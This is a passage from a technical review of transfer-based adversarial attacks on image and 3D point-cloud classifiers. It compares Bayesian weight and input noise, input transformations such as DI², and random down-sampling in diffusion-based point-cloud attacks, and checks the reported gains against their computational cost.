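The last term is new and penalizes the substitute if its loss changes steeply with the input, because the attack uses the gradient with respect to the input. Li and colleagues approximate the term's gradient in the same way as for the weights. With their ImageNet settings, the update is 10 times the gradient at slightly shifted weights, plus 10 times the gradient at slightly shifted images, minus 19 times the ordinary gradient. Each training step takes three forward and backward passes, so ten epochs need about as much computation as thirty ordinary ones.

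With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, the worst change to an ImageNet image has length λₑ = 1. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, it would change each by about two thirds of a level on the usual 0–255 scale. A person couldn't see it, but it points in the most damaging direction, so fine-tuning against it is a weak form of adversarial training. Li and colleagues note the resemblance.

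After fine-tuning, they fit the weight distribution with SWAG but go back to plain Gaussian noise for the input, now with σₑ = 0.01. They advise against fitting both distributions at once because the two would no longer be independent, there would be more settings to tune, and the input distribution is hard to model when the weights are very random. The independence argument is puzzling, since the attack without fine-tuning also fits the input noise while the weights vary. The other two reasons are more convincing, but the paper's tables contain no result for the combination to support the advice.

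### Ten victims, half of them not convolutional

The new experiments use the same ResNet-50 substitute and budget of 8/255 but a different set of victims. Only four of the ten are older convolutional networks (VGG-19, Inception v3, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121). The others are ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network; four vision transformers; and MLP-Mixer-B, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The group averages below are calculated from the results for each victim.

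| Attack | Fine-tuned | Older convolutional (4) | ConvNeXt-B | Transformers (4) | MLP-Mixer-B | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | No | 37.3% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 20.47% |
| Plain noise in weights and input | No | 77.3% | 36.9% | 19.4% | 27.1% | 45.09% |
| Plain weight noise, fitted input noise | No | 88.9% | 45.4% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 56.39% |
| Earlier method, weights only | Yes | 94.1% | 52.8% | 25.1% | 31.0% | 56.06% |
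| Plain noise in weights and input | Yes | 95.7% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 49.7% | 65.47% |
| SWAG weights, plain input noise | Yes | 98.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 61.0% | 75.20% |

The earlier method averaged 91.33% on its original ten victims but averages 56.06% here because the new victims are harder. Results can also differ widely between victims with the same name. On DeiT-B, the earlier paper reported 43.53% for this method and the follow-up reports 17.88%, using different test images and possibly different trained weights.

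The joint method's 19.14-point lead comes almost entirely from the victims that least resemble the substitute. The weights-only method already reached 94% success on the older convolutional networks, but the joint method more than doubled the success rate on the transformers, which closes much of the gap between the two kinds of victim.

With fitted input noise and no fine-tuning, the attack matches the earlier fine-tuned method on average. It does 6 points better on transformers and 5 points worse on the older convolutional networks. Previously, the version available to an attacker without training data was clearly weaker than LinBP or ILA++. With fitted input noise, it beats all the other methods in the new comparison that don't fine-tune, the best of which reaches 44.47%.

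### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues varied the two worst-case lengths, λ for the weights and λₑ for the images, and tuned the remaining settings for each combination on 500 separate images. The table gives the average success on the ten ordinary victims for four values of λ. The last column gives the average on five adversarially trained victims, where λ made little difference. A dash means fine-tuning failed to converge.

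| λₑ (images) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Adversarially trained victims, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.66% | 54.24% | 55.58% | 51.67% | 10.86% |
| 0.5 | 71.22% | 73.78% | 72.81% | 66.02% | 12.77% |
| 1 | 74.33% | 75.60% | 75.20% | 70.78% | 14.11% |
| 5 | 66.00% | 67.51% | 65.84% | – | 20.47% |
| 10 | 47.43% | 49.09% | – | – | 22.72% |

Most of the improvement comes from the input penalty. With no penalty on the weights, increasing λₑ from 0 to 1 raises the attack success rate from 47.66% to 74.33%. At λₑ = 1, the weight penalty, which was the main idea of the earlier fine-tuning, adds at most 1.3 percentage points.

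The cell with λ = 1 and λₑ = 0 reaches 55.58%, no better than the weights-only method's 56.06%, although the attack could average over noisy inputs and its noise level was presumably tuned. If so, noise during the attack adds little to a substitute fine-tuned only for flatness in its weights, even though it added 17 points to the untouched network. The fine-tuned method's gain therefore probably comes less from averaging over noisy images than from training on slightly damaged ones. The table doesn't include the test that would settle this, an attack with λₑ = 1 and no input noise.

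Li et al. also varied M and S, with and without fine-tuning. Success rose with the number of sampled networks and with the number of noise patterns, but they show this only in a shaded chart, without giving the rates in the text. The trend agrees with the argument that more samples give a more accurate gradient. A tester still can't tell from it how far success would fall from 75.20% with, say, M = S = 2, which would take 4 gradient evaluations per step instead of 25. They didn't test the noise scale σₑ separately and report only the two values they chose, so it's unclear how sensitive the method is to it.

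### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the joint method raises the average from 83.44% to 85.52%, a gain of only 2.08 points. The attack uses a ResNet-18 substitute and a budget of 4/255, and all six victim models are convolutional.

| Victim | Weights only | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 85.23% | 88.04% |
| WRN-28-10 | 94.37% | 94.39% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 95.38% | 95.61% |
| DenseNet-BC | 93.56% | 93.65% |
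| PyramidNet-272 | 48.46% | 55.80% |
| GDAS | 83.61% | 85.63% |

Three of the victim models were already close to the maximum success rate, and more than half of the gain comes from PyramidNet-272. The image penalty is also much weaker on CIFAR-10, with λₑ = 0.01 instead of 1. Since that penalty seems to produce most of the improvement on ImageNet, the small gain is unsurprising. Without fine-tuning, input noise still matters a lot. The joint attack reaches 68.03%, against 64.10% for LinBP and 43.51% for I-FGSM.

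### Defended victims

Against five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the joint method improves only slightly on the weights-only method, with a success rate of 13.33% compared with 11.12%. Larger values of λₑ make the substitute more robust, and its adversarial examples then transfer better to robust victims. At λₑ = 10, success on robust victims reaches 22.72%, but success on ordinary victims falls to about 48%. DRA, a method that fine-tunes the substitute to push adversarial examples away from the distribution of normal images, reaches 17.68% on the robust victims and 62.03% on the ordinary ones. The joint method with λₑ = 5 has higher success rates than DRA on both.

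So a tester can use λₑ to choose between an ordinary substitute and a fairly robust one. A tester who doesn't know how the victim model was trained would do well to try both.

The gain is much larger against randomized smoothing. The joint attack succeeded 85.04% of the time against a smoothed ResNet-50, compared with 26.76% for the weights-only method. Both the attack and the smoothed classifier's vote average over Gaussian noise on the image, so the attack optimizes nearly the same quantity that the defence computes, but on a different network. This similarity probably explains most of the gain, so the result is poor evidence about other defences. It also doesn't contradict smoothing's guarantee, which only covers perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length.

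### Random transformations of the image

Gaussian noise came later than other ways to vary the input. Fang (2024), in *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, notes that adversarial examples are often sensitive to minor transformations. Some older attacks reduce this sensitivity by transforming the image before computing the gradient. The comparison includes four of these attacks.

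**DI²** resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) enlarged a 299-pixel image to between 299 and 329 pixels and padded it to 330, which allows about 11,400 different results. At each step, the attack transforms the image with probability p, usually 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It uses one random draw per step and doesn't average over several.

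**SI** (scale-invariant) makes copies of the input with the pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and averages the gradients of the copies. The scales are fixed, so the method is not random.

**Admix** blends in a small portion of images from other categories. It includes SI's rescaled copies and averages over all of them.

**TI** (translation-invariant) aims at the average gradient over shifted copies of the image. Let T_k shift an image by k pixels and let w_k be the weight of that shift. A gradient at a shifted image has to be shifted back before averaging, and if small shifts hardly affect the network's gradient, then

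$$\sum_k w_k\,T_{-k}\big(\nabla L(T_k x)\big)\ \approx\ \sum_k w_k\,T_{-k}\big(\nabla L(x)\big) = W * \nabla L(x)$$

The right-hand side is the original gradient blurred by a fixed kernel W, so the attack needs only one gradient. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, neighbouring gradient values of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8 give a blurred middle value of 0.325, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it.

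| Attack | Random | Gradients per step | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | No | 1 | 20.47% | 43.51% |
| TI | No | 1, blurred | 23.13% | 43.63% |
| SI | No | Several | 27.87% | 50.37% |
| Admix | Yes | Several | 38.19% | 53.68% |
| DI² | Yes | 1 | 44.47% | 56.87% |
| Joint method, no fine-tuning | Yes | 25 | 56.39% | 68.03% |

DI² comes surprisingly close to plain Gaussian noise in both weights and input, trailing it by 0.62 points while using one gradient per step instead of 25. The two attacks also succeed on much the same victims. DI² averages 76.7% on the older convolutional networks and 19.2% on the transformers, against 77.3% and 19.4% for Gaussian noise.

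The most likely reason is that DI² averages over steps. Like Ghost Networks, it makes a fresh random draw at each step, so errors that depend on the image's exact size and position tend to cancel over 50 steps. TI's blur can't do this because it never runs the network on a shifted image. In TA-Bench, their benchmark for comparing such attacks, Li and colleagues used real shifts for TI because they found them more effective than the blur.

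The original DI² experiments are consistent with the idea that the transformations keep the attack from overfitting. Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once and tested on a seventh, rotating through all seven. On average, DI² raised success on the held-out network from 25.1% to 50.8% and lowered it on the attacked networks from 96.7% to 90.9%. Success on the held-out networks kept rising with p, up to p = 1, where the attack never uses the untouched image. Their own hypothesis is that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, so an example that stays adversarial under small transformations lies in a region that several networks misclassify. They left testing it to later work.

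The type of transformation matters as well. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) proposes that more varied images improve transfer as long as they keep their meaning, but that they also make the gradient unstable, so the attack must average over several of them. The toy example showed the same trade-off. *Structure Invariant Transformation* also treats Admix as stronger than DI², the reverse of the order above. The rankings may depend on the number of steps and on whether the attack uses momentum. They may also depend on the substitute, since *The Scissors Effect* (2026) separates substitutes by how they were trained and finds that resizing can hurt transfer as well as help it.

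DI² doesn't always help. With Inception v3 as the substitute, it fooled three adversarially trained networks 2.8% to 5.5% of the time, less often than one-step FGSM did (3.6% to 8.0%).

### Putting them together

These attacks change different things, so an attacker can combine them. TA-Bench tested many combinations on ten ImageNet networks, using each in turn as the substitute. It gave every method one transformed copy per step, because SI and Admix originally average over several copies, which improves any of these attacks. The best combination used uniform noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, DI², real shifts and a form of momentum, and it reduced the victims' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding SI weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%.

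The joint Bayesian method also gains from DI², though much less than the weights-only method does:

| Substitute | Alone | With DI² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method, no fine-tuning | 56.39% | 65.48% | 9.09 |
| Weights only, fine-tuned | 56.06% | 70.19% | 14.13 |
| Joint method, fine-tuned | 75.20% | 78.73% | 3.53 |

Li and colleagues' best reported average is 78.73%. But random resizing cuts the joint method's lead over the weights-only method from 19.14 points to 8.54, so much of the original lead came from comparing an attack that varied its input with one that didn't. A fair baseline for any new form of input noise is a weight-randomizing attack with DI² added, which requires no extra gradient evaluations.

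After adding DI², the joint method's remaining advantage over the weights-only method is mostly on the transformers, where it averages 65.2% success compared with 48.1%. Momentum and ILA++ also raised the joint method's success on the transformers and MLP-Mixer-B, but lowered it on all five convolutional victim models, by up to 1.8 points.

Later attacks build on this combination. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, 2025) optimizes over input transformations and random perturbations together, and reports higher success rates with less computation than earlier methods on both images and 3D point clouds.

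## Down-sampling 3D point clouds at random

Points can be deleted from a 3D point cloud without putting anything in their place, whereas an image classifier expects a full grid of pixels, so a deleted pixel must still be given some colour. A point cloud has no grid, and the order of its points doesn't matter. A chair with half its points removed is still the same chair, sampled more sparsely, and the usual classifiers accept the smaller cloud. *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models* (Dai and Xiao, 2024) uses this to randomize the input of a transfer attack. At each step, the attack deletes random points from several copies of the cloud and averages the copies' gradients.

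The output of PointNet, the pioneering network for raw points, does not depend on the order of the points. PointNet applies the same small network to every point to compute a list of feature values, then uses max pooling to keep only the largest value of each feature across all points. If five points have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some feature, the maximum is 0.9 in any order, and deleting any of the other four points leaves it unchanged.

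Max pooling also suggests why random deletion might help an attack. For this feature, the gradient reaches only the point that holds the maximum. If each point stays with probability 0.5, the point with the largest value holds the maximum in half of the draws, the second largest in a quarter, and so on, so the averaged gradient reaches all five points. Dai and Xiao don't offer this explanation, but PointNet, which uses max pooling, is their default substitute. An attack that moves many points should also depend less on which points a particular network uses.

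The method assumes that a cloud keeps its label when it loses some points, and that assumption depends on choosing the points at random. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the 200 points, out of 1,024 in each test object, that mattered most to a separately trained PointNet. PointNet's accuracy dropped from 87.64% to 59.64%.

Random deletion seems to do some harm too. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred a weak attack from PointNet to DGCNN, a network that links neighbouring points in a graph. The attack succeeded 1.4% of the time on the full clouds and 11.9% of the time on randomly down-sampled versions of them. The attack was the same, so the deletions themselves probably caused most of the extra errors.

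### Completing a shape under attack

Dai and Xiao's attack, 3DAdvDiff, takes 200 points of an object and uses a diffusion model to generate the other 1,848 points of a 2,048-point cloud. During generation, it steers the new points toward a shape that the substitute model mislabels. I-FGSM, by contrast, alters a finished object.

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to real shapes over 1,000 steps and teaches the network to predict that noise. Generation runs the other way. It starts from random points and at each step computes

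$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(\tilde{x}_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t, z_0, t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here z₀ is the given partial shape, which never changes, and x̃ₜ is the generated points at step t. The network's noise prediction is ε_θ, β_t is the amount of noise that training adds at step t, α_t is 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to t. The last term adds a little fresh noise. Dai and Xiao use an existing model, PVD, without retraining it.

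In the last 200 of the 1,000 steps, the attack also pushes the generated points in the direction that raises the substitute's loss:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} \leftarrow \tilde{x}_{t-1} + a\,\beta_t\,\nabla L(f(x_t), y), \qquad a = 0.4$$

The published formula has a minus sign in front of the gradient. Since L is the loss for the correct label, subtracting its gradient would make the classifier more confident in that label, so an untargeted attack needs a plus sign. Dai and Xiao don't modify the first 800 steps because the cloud is still disorganized then.

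The push keeps the gradient's size, while I-FGSM keeps only its sign. Each step moves only the 200 generated points with the highest saliency scores and clips each push to 0.16. A point's score is the sum of its gradient components along x, y and z. In the formula as written, positive and negative components can cancel, so a point with gradient (3, −3, 0) scores zero and does not move, while one with gradient (0.1, 0, 0) can. Summing the absolute values would avoid this.

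### Five down-sampled copies per step

The gradient in the push is a Monte Carlo estimate. At each guided step, the attack makes M = 5 copies of the current cloud and keeps each generated point in each copy with probability 0.5. The 200 given points always stay. It then averages the five gradients:

$$\nabla L_{MU}(f(x_t), y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\nabla L(f(x_s), y)$$

A copy contains 200 + 1,848/2 = 1,124 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. The given points make up 10% of the full cloud but 18% of a typical copy, so the classifier gives them somewhat more weight in a copy than it would in the full cloud.

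A generated point is missing from all five copies with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, so at any one step about 58 of the 1,848 points receive no gradient and can't move. This matters little, because the attack draws new copies at every step and a typical point misses only about six of the 200 guided steps. The attack uses 1,000 different subsets of points over those steps.

With one substitute, five copies take five gradient evaluations per guided step, or 1,000 for the whole shape. Dai and Xiao's full method attacks three substitutes at once (PointNet, DGCNN and RPC), which brings the total to 15 per step and 3,000 per shape. It combines the three networks' outputs before computing the loss and weights each network by the share of clouds it still classifies correctly. This directs the attack toward networks it has not yet fooled, which averaging separate losses does not do. However, the method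 does average the losses across the five copies.

### Results on chairs

The main test uses ShapeNet, a collection of 42,003 object models in 55 categories. Dai and Xiao measured the effect of each part of the method on one category, chairs. Two of the four versions use only PointNet as the substitute, and the other two use PointNet, DGCNN and RPC. The table gives success rates against the other classifiers, but only five of these are victims in all four versions. The five-victim averages for the first two versions are calculated from the paper's individual results.

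| Victim | Plain attack | With down-sampling | With three substitutes | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 60.6% | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.5% |
| PointConv | 23.5% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 91.3% |
| CurveNet | 9.8% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 88.6% |
| PCT (a transformer) | 6.9% | 68.1% | 45.3% | 65.8% |
| GDANet | 8.9% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 85.6% |
| **Average of these five** | 21.9% | 78.1% | 65.2% | 85.2% |
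| DGCNN | 8.7% | 78.6% | substitute | substitute |
| RPC | 14.9% | 59.5% | substitute | substitute |
| **Average of all seven** | 19.0% | 75.5% | – | – |
| Gradient evaluations per guided step | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Down-sampling raised the average success rate over seven victim models by 56.5 points, more than adding two further architectures did. Similarly, using random weights in one ResNet-50 did slightly better than a plain ensemble of four image networks. Once the attack includes down-sampling, the rest of the method adds only 7.0 points, requires three times as many gradient evaluations, and slightly lowers success on PCT.

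The ablation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra gradients. The version with down-sampling uses five times as many as the plain attack, and Dai and Xiao didn't test a plain attack with five times as many guided steps. They found that transfer improves as M grows but the attack takes considerably longer, and they show this only in a chart. M = 1 would be a useful test, because DI² gets most of its benefit from a single random draw per step. With 200 guided steps, one down-sampled copy per step would still average over 200 subsets. A tester short of time could try that version first.

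### Is this model uncertainty?

Dai and Xiao call the down-sampling "model uncertainty", comparing it with Monte Carlo dropout and citing Li and colleagues' Bayesian substitute as the precedent. But Monte Carlo dropout in effect changes the network's weights, while deleting a point changes only the input. PointNet applies the same weights to every point, and because the order is arbitrary, the seventh point of one chair does not correspond to the seventh point of another.

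One could instead treat the deletion as part of a random classifier that down-samples each cloud before classifying it. The attack does raise the average loss of such a classifier, but the distribution of these classifiers isn't a posterior because it doesn't depend on the training data. A posterior over weights usually narrows as the training set grows, whereas the keep probability would stay at 0.5 however large the set was. Gal and Ghahramani's proof also assumes that training used the same dropout, and Dai and Xiao report no training on down-sampled clouds.

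The Bayesian reading would add something if it led to a prediction that doesn't follow from the simpler one. For example, if the copies behave like different networks, they should disagree about a shape where separately trained networks disagree. One could test this by comparing the averaged gradient with the victims' gradients, as Wu and colleagues did for noisy images. Dai and Xiao measured the similarity of gradients between architectures and found that it varied a lot, but don't report how down-sampling changed it.

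Down-sampling is therefore a way to randomize the input, like DI² and Gaussian noise. An attacker with training data could also randomize the substitute model's weights, a combination that worked well on images. Anyone who mistook down-sampling for weight sampling might think the method already did this.

### What else differs from ordinary attacks

Dai and Xiao's main results cover three ShapeNet categories: airplanes, chairs and cars. The full method has an average success rate of 90.1% on the five victims, while PGD, an iterative attack much like I-FGSM, averages 0.9% on seven. The best earlier attack, PF-Attack, averages 6.2%. Several differences besides random down-sampling contribute to this gap.

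The earlier attacks used one substitute and the full method used three. The plain diffusion attack also used only PointNet and reached 36.6%, so diffusion alone accounts for much of the gap. To test the other parts without diffusion, Dai and Xiao added them all to three existing attacks and ran these on every ShapeNet category. The averages below cover the five victims that are never substitutes. The paper gives the first column only as an average over seven victims (9.2% for PGD), so the figures here are recalculated.

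| Attack | Alone | With all the added parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.3% | 25.0% | 15.7 |
| SI-Adv | 9.7% | 25.8% | 16.1 |
| AdvPC | 7.3% | 33.8% | 26.5 |

The gains are much smaller than the 63 points that the same parts added to the diffusion attack on chairs. PGD with these parts fooled DGCNN and RPC, its additional substitutes, 93.6% and 96.1% of the time, but fooled PCT and GDANet less than 15% of the time. Despite the down-sampling, it seems to overfit to three networks instead of one. Because the test adds all the parts at once, down-sampling could account for anywhere from almost none of the gain to most of it. This is the closest evidence available on whether random down-sampling helps an ordinary perturbation attack, and it is much less encouraging than the result on chairs.

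For each partial shape, Dai and Xiao generate 20 versions from different views and keep only those that fool the substitutes. This makes near-perfect success on PointNet almost automatic. If each version had only a 30% chance of fooling PointNet, at least one of 20 independent versions would succeed 99.9% of the time. Keeping only successes may also favour odd or ambiguous shapes, which other classifiers would mislabel too. The baselines do not get to choose among 20 attempts. This problem affects the ablation less, provided that all the variants it compares used the same selection rule.

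An ordinary attack starts from an object with a known label and limits how far each point can move. 3DAdvDiff generates most of the object, and nobody has checked that the result still looks like a chair. The tables don't give the victim models' error rate on shapes completed without any adversarial push, which would show how much of the 90.1% comes from the attack. This is a serious concern because a variant in the paper's supplement, which generates the whole shape without a given part or multiple views, transferred better than the plain attack (26.8% against 19.0% on chairs), but its shapes were worse.

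The baselines may move a coordinate by at most 0.16 in total. 3DAdvDiff applies the limit to the push at each step, so 200 pushes can add up to more. Dai and Xiao partly address this by generating each shape twice from the same random noise, with and without the attack, and measuring the distance between the two. The Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, was 0.14 × 10⁻², against 0.46 × 10⁻² for PGD. The pushes therefore seem modest in practice.

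PVD's public versions cover only three categories, all among the largest in ShapeNet. Classifiers are hard to fool on these categories because they have seen many examples of them. Dai and Xiao note that the five largest categories hold half of the data but supply only 14% of PGD's successes. On the eight largest categories of ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-made objects, the full method reached 97.2%, compared with 40.7% for PF-Attack and 24.1% for PGD. The method's lead is smaller on this data but still large.

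The baselines may also be weak. Ji and colleagues used the same eight classifiers, PointNet substitute and budget of 0.16 on ModelNet40. In their benchmark, PGD examples raised the average error of the other seven classifiers from 10.7% to 79.9%. They tested all 40 categories and counted objects that the classifiers already got wrong, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 24.1% and 79.9%. The PGD settings probably differ as well. Running both attacks would show how far 3DAdvDiff is ahead of PGD.

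### Random sampling as a defence

Defenders also delete points at random. Simple random sampling (SRS) classifies a random subset of the cloud, so that a perturbation which depends on particular points may lose some of them. Dai and Xiao tested it along with four other defences:

- **Statistical outlier removal (SOR)** computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes points whose distance is unusually large. Ji and colleagues use two neighbours and a threshold of the mean plus 1.1 standard deviations. With a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.010, every point above 0.041 goes.
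- **DUP-Net** applies SOR and then uses a second network to add points. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains, the aim is to bring back the density that the first step removed. *DUP-Net* (2018) compares this with increasing the resolution of an image.
- **IF-Defense** also starts with SOR, then estimates the object's surface with a network and moves the points toward an evenly spaced covering of it.
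- **Hybrid training** retrains the classifier on three kinds of adversarial clouds, with points added, removed or shifted.

The table gives success rates for attacks on a PointNet that the attacker can fully inspect, before and after each defence.

| Defence | PGD | PF-Attack | Plain diffusion attack | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SRS | 5.9% | 8.5% | 82.2% | 85.9% |
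| SOR | 1.0% | 3.6% | 9.9% | 49.1% |
| DUP-Net | 0.7% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 36.9% |
| IF-Defense | 13.8% | 13.9% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Hybrid training | 1.9% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 96.1% |

Dai and Xiao say that 3DAdvDiff withstands random sampling because it uses model uncertainty, but their own ablation contradicts this. The plain attack, without down-sampling or the three added substitutes, already succeeds 82.2% of the time against SRS, and adding both raises this by 3.7 points. The resistance must come mainly from something the plain attack already has. The generated shapes may be wrong as a whole, in which case deleting a quarter of the points would not correct them. PointNet might also mislabel some of them without any attack.

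The full method does much better than the plain attack against SOR and DUP-Net. Dai and Xiao attribute this to moving only the 200 most salient points per step, which leaves fewer outliers, and they attribute the lower score against IF-Defense to the same choice. Hybrid training, by contrast, gives the victim new weights, so attacking it with gradients from the original PointNet amounts to a transfer attack. The jump from 9.4% to 96.1% therefore fits the better transfer on chairs.

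"Random sampling" also covers defences of different strengths. Ji and colleagues delete 500 of 1,024 points, or 49%. Dai and Xiao follow their settings but use clouds of 2,048 points, so deleting 500 would remove only 24%. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) also deletes 500. The paper that introduced PF-Attack deletes 128 of 1,024, or 12.5%, and reports that the attack still succeeded 51.28% of the time at a budget of 0.18. Dai and Xiao report success rates for the same attack of 47.5% on ModelNet40 and 8.5% on ShapeNet. Success rates against SRS are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of points deleted and the dataset.

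Tang and colleagues' results raise a further doubt about SRS, which is a poor defence against transfer attacks. SRS sharply lowers the success of most attacks when the victim is the substitute itself (PF-Attack falls from 94.0% to 53.2%), but it tends to raise success slightly when the victim is a different network. For example, PF-Attack examples made on PointNet fooled PCT 23.4% of the time without SRS and 28.0% with it. Transferred examples have already lost whatever depended on the exact points of the substitute's cloud, so SRS has little left to remove, and the sparser cloud is harder for the victim to classify.

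### Running time

The full method takes 60.8 seconds to generate one adversarial example, compared with 1.1 seconds for PGD, 2.5 for AdvPC and 38.6 for PF-Attack. Most of its 1,000 denoising steps only form the shape. DDIM, a faster sampler, needs 200 steps and cuts the time to 13.5 seconds. The success rate falls only slightly, from 90.1% to 89.9%, but the Chamfer distance rises from 0.14 to 0.18.

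Dai and Xiao don't say whether these times cover one version of each shape or all 20. If they cover one, generating all 20 takes about 20 minutes, or four and a half with DDIM. Dai and Xiao also name slow generation as the main weakness of their attack. Times from different papers are hard to compare, since PF-Attack takes 38.6 seconds in their measurements, 18 in two other papers and 6 in a fourth.

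### Factorization, shared features and subspaces

Other transfer attacks on point clouds keep the original object and perturb its points. In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) pass the perturbed cloud through an auto-encoder, which compresses and rebuilds the shape, and require the rebuilt cloud to fool the substitute too. *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (2022) comes closest to random down-sampling. It randomly scales and shears the cloud during the attack so that the perturbation fits the substitute less closely, much as DI² resizes images.

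*Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PF-Attack, which deletes part of the perturbation, whereas Dai and Xiao delete part of the cloud. At each step, a random mask assigns each coordinate's shift to one of two sub-perturbations with equal probability. The attack optimizes the full perturbation and both parts together, which takes about three gradient evaluations per step. Like Ghost Networks and DI², it averages over steps, drawing a new split at each one.

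The idea came from a test on 250 objects. He and colleagues split successful perturbations at random and found that each part alone still fooled PointNet 84% to 85% of the time at a budget of 0.18. They argue that a perturbation whose parts also work lies further beyond the boundary between labels, so a victim with a slightly different boundary should also get it wrong. Their formula doesn't match this argument. For the full perturbation and for each part, the attack minimizes

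$$v = \left(\max_{y' \ne y} g_{y'} - g_y\right)^2$$

where g_y is the probability of the correct label and the maximum runs over the wrong ones. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for the correct label and 0.05 for the best wrong one, which gives v = 0.72. Swapping them gives the same value, and the smallest possible v is 0, where the two are equal and the cloud lies exactly on the boundary. The published term therefore pulls each part toward the boundary and, once it has crossed, holds it there. The attack also includes an ordinary loss for the full perturbation, which does push outward.

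The random splits seem to work. With PointNet as the substitute, removing the whole term cut average success on three victim networks from 42.6% to 9.1%. Attacks also transferred worse with masks that put the entire perturbation in one part than with any real split. Dividing the perturbation into three or four parts worked less well than dividing it into two, perhaps because smaller parts seldom fool the network by themselves. PF-Attack's success rate, averaged over four choices of substitute network, was 40.2% at a budget of 0.18, compared with 30.8% for AdvPC.

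Later methods gained more without random sampling. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that different classifiers rely on much the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. Their attack, CFG, weights the values in a middle layer of the substitute by how strongly they affect the decision, then tries to destroy the important ones. With DGCNN, the second of the four convolutional layers they tried worked best, and they suggest that later layers contain features specific to one network. CFG averaged 53.1% in the test where PF-Attack reached 40.2%, and 63.6% against 46.8% at a budget of 0.45.

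Tang and colleagues' method, CoSA, limits the perturbation to a few directions in the space of plausible shapes. An auto-encoder turns a cloud into 384 numbers, which CoSA approximates with a combination of five typical examples from the object's category. It then changes the examples along only three shared directions and decodes the result. The averages below are calculated from Tang and colleagues' results on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the substitute, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba as victims, and a budget of 0.18. The last column is for attacks on PointNet itself.

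| Attack | Randomness | Average on three victims | Time per example | Success on PointNet with SRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | None in the input | 22.6% | – | 60.5% |
| PF-Attack | One random split per step | 28.8% | 18.0 s | 53.2% |
| CFG | None in the input | 40.2% | 6.2 s | 75.3% |
| CoSA | None in the input | 55.5% | 10.3 s | 95.2% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the substitute model. With PointMamba as the substitute, CFG averaged 11.1%, below PF-Attack's 16.5%, while CoSA reached 39.3%. PointMamba may not have the features that PointNet shares with other networks.

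Neither CFG's nor CoSA's experiments include 3DAdvDiff. PF-Attack appears in all three papers, but its success varies too much with each paper's categories and datasets for us to use it to compare the papers' results. CoSA also raises success against SRS to 95.2% without down-sampling during the attack, which is further evidence that an attack doesn't need random sampling to resist SRS.

CoSA's ablation may help explain why Dai and Xiao's additions improved the diffusion attack so much more than PGD. Attacking the auto-encoder's latent code without CoSA's two restrictions averaged 23.2% on the three victims. Limiting the attack to a few directions raised this to 27.1%, and rebuilding each object from typical examples of its category raised it to 52.5%. Both CoSA and 3DAdvDiff use a learned model of shapes, which stops the attack from scattering individual points. PGD has no such model, so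 its averaged gradient may still produce a perturbation that fools only the substitutes. Testing this would require a version of CoSA that averages over down-sampled copies, with the number of gradient evaluations held fixed.

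## Checking a reported gain and its cost

When a paper reports that a randomized attack raises the success rate by 20 points, some of that gain may come from extra gradient computations, easier victim models or a weak baseline. A reader can often find out which with simple arithmetic on the paper's numbers.

### Count the gradient evaluations

The number of gradients computed to attack one input is the number of steps times the number of gradients per step. If the attacker makes several attempts and keeps the best, the total includes the gradients from all of them.

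| Attack | Steps | Gradients per step | Gradient evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| LGV, as Li and colleagues ran it | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Joint Bayesian method, M = S = 5 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 3DAdvDiff, one version of a shape | 200 | 15 | 3,000 |
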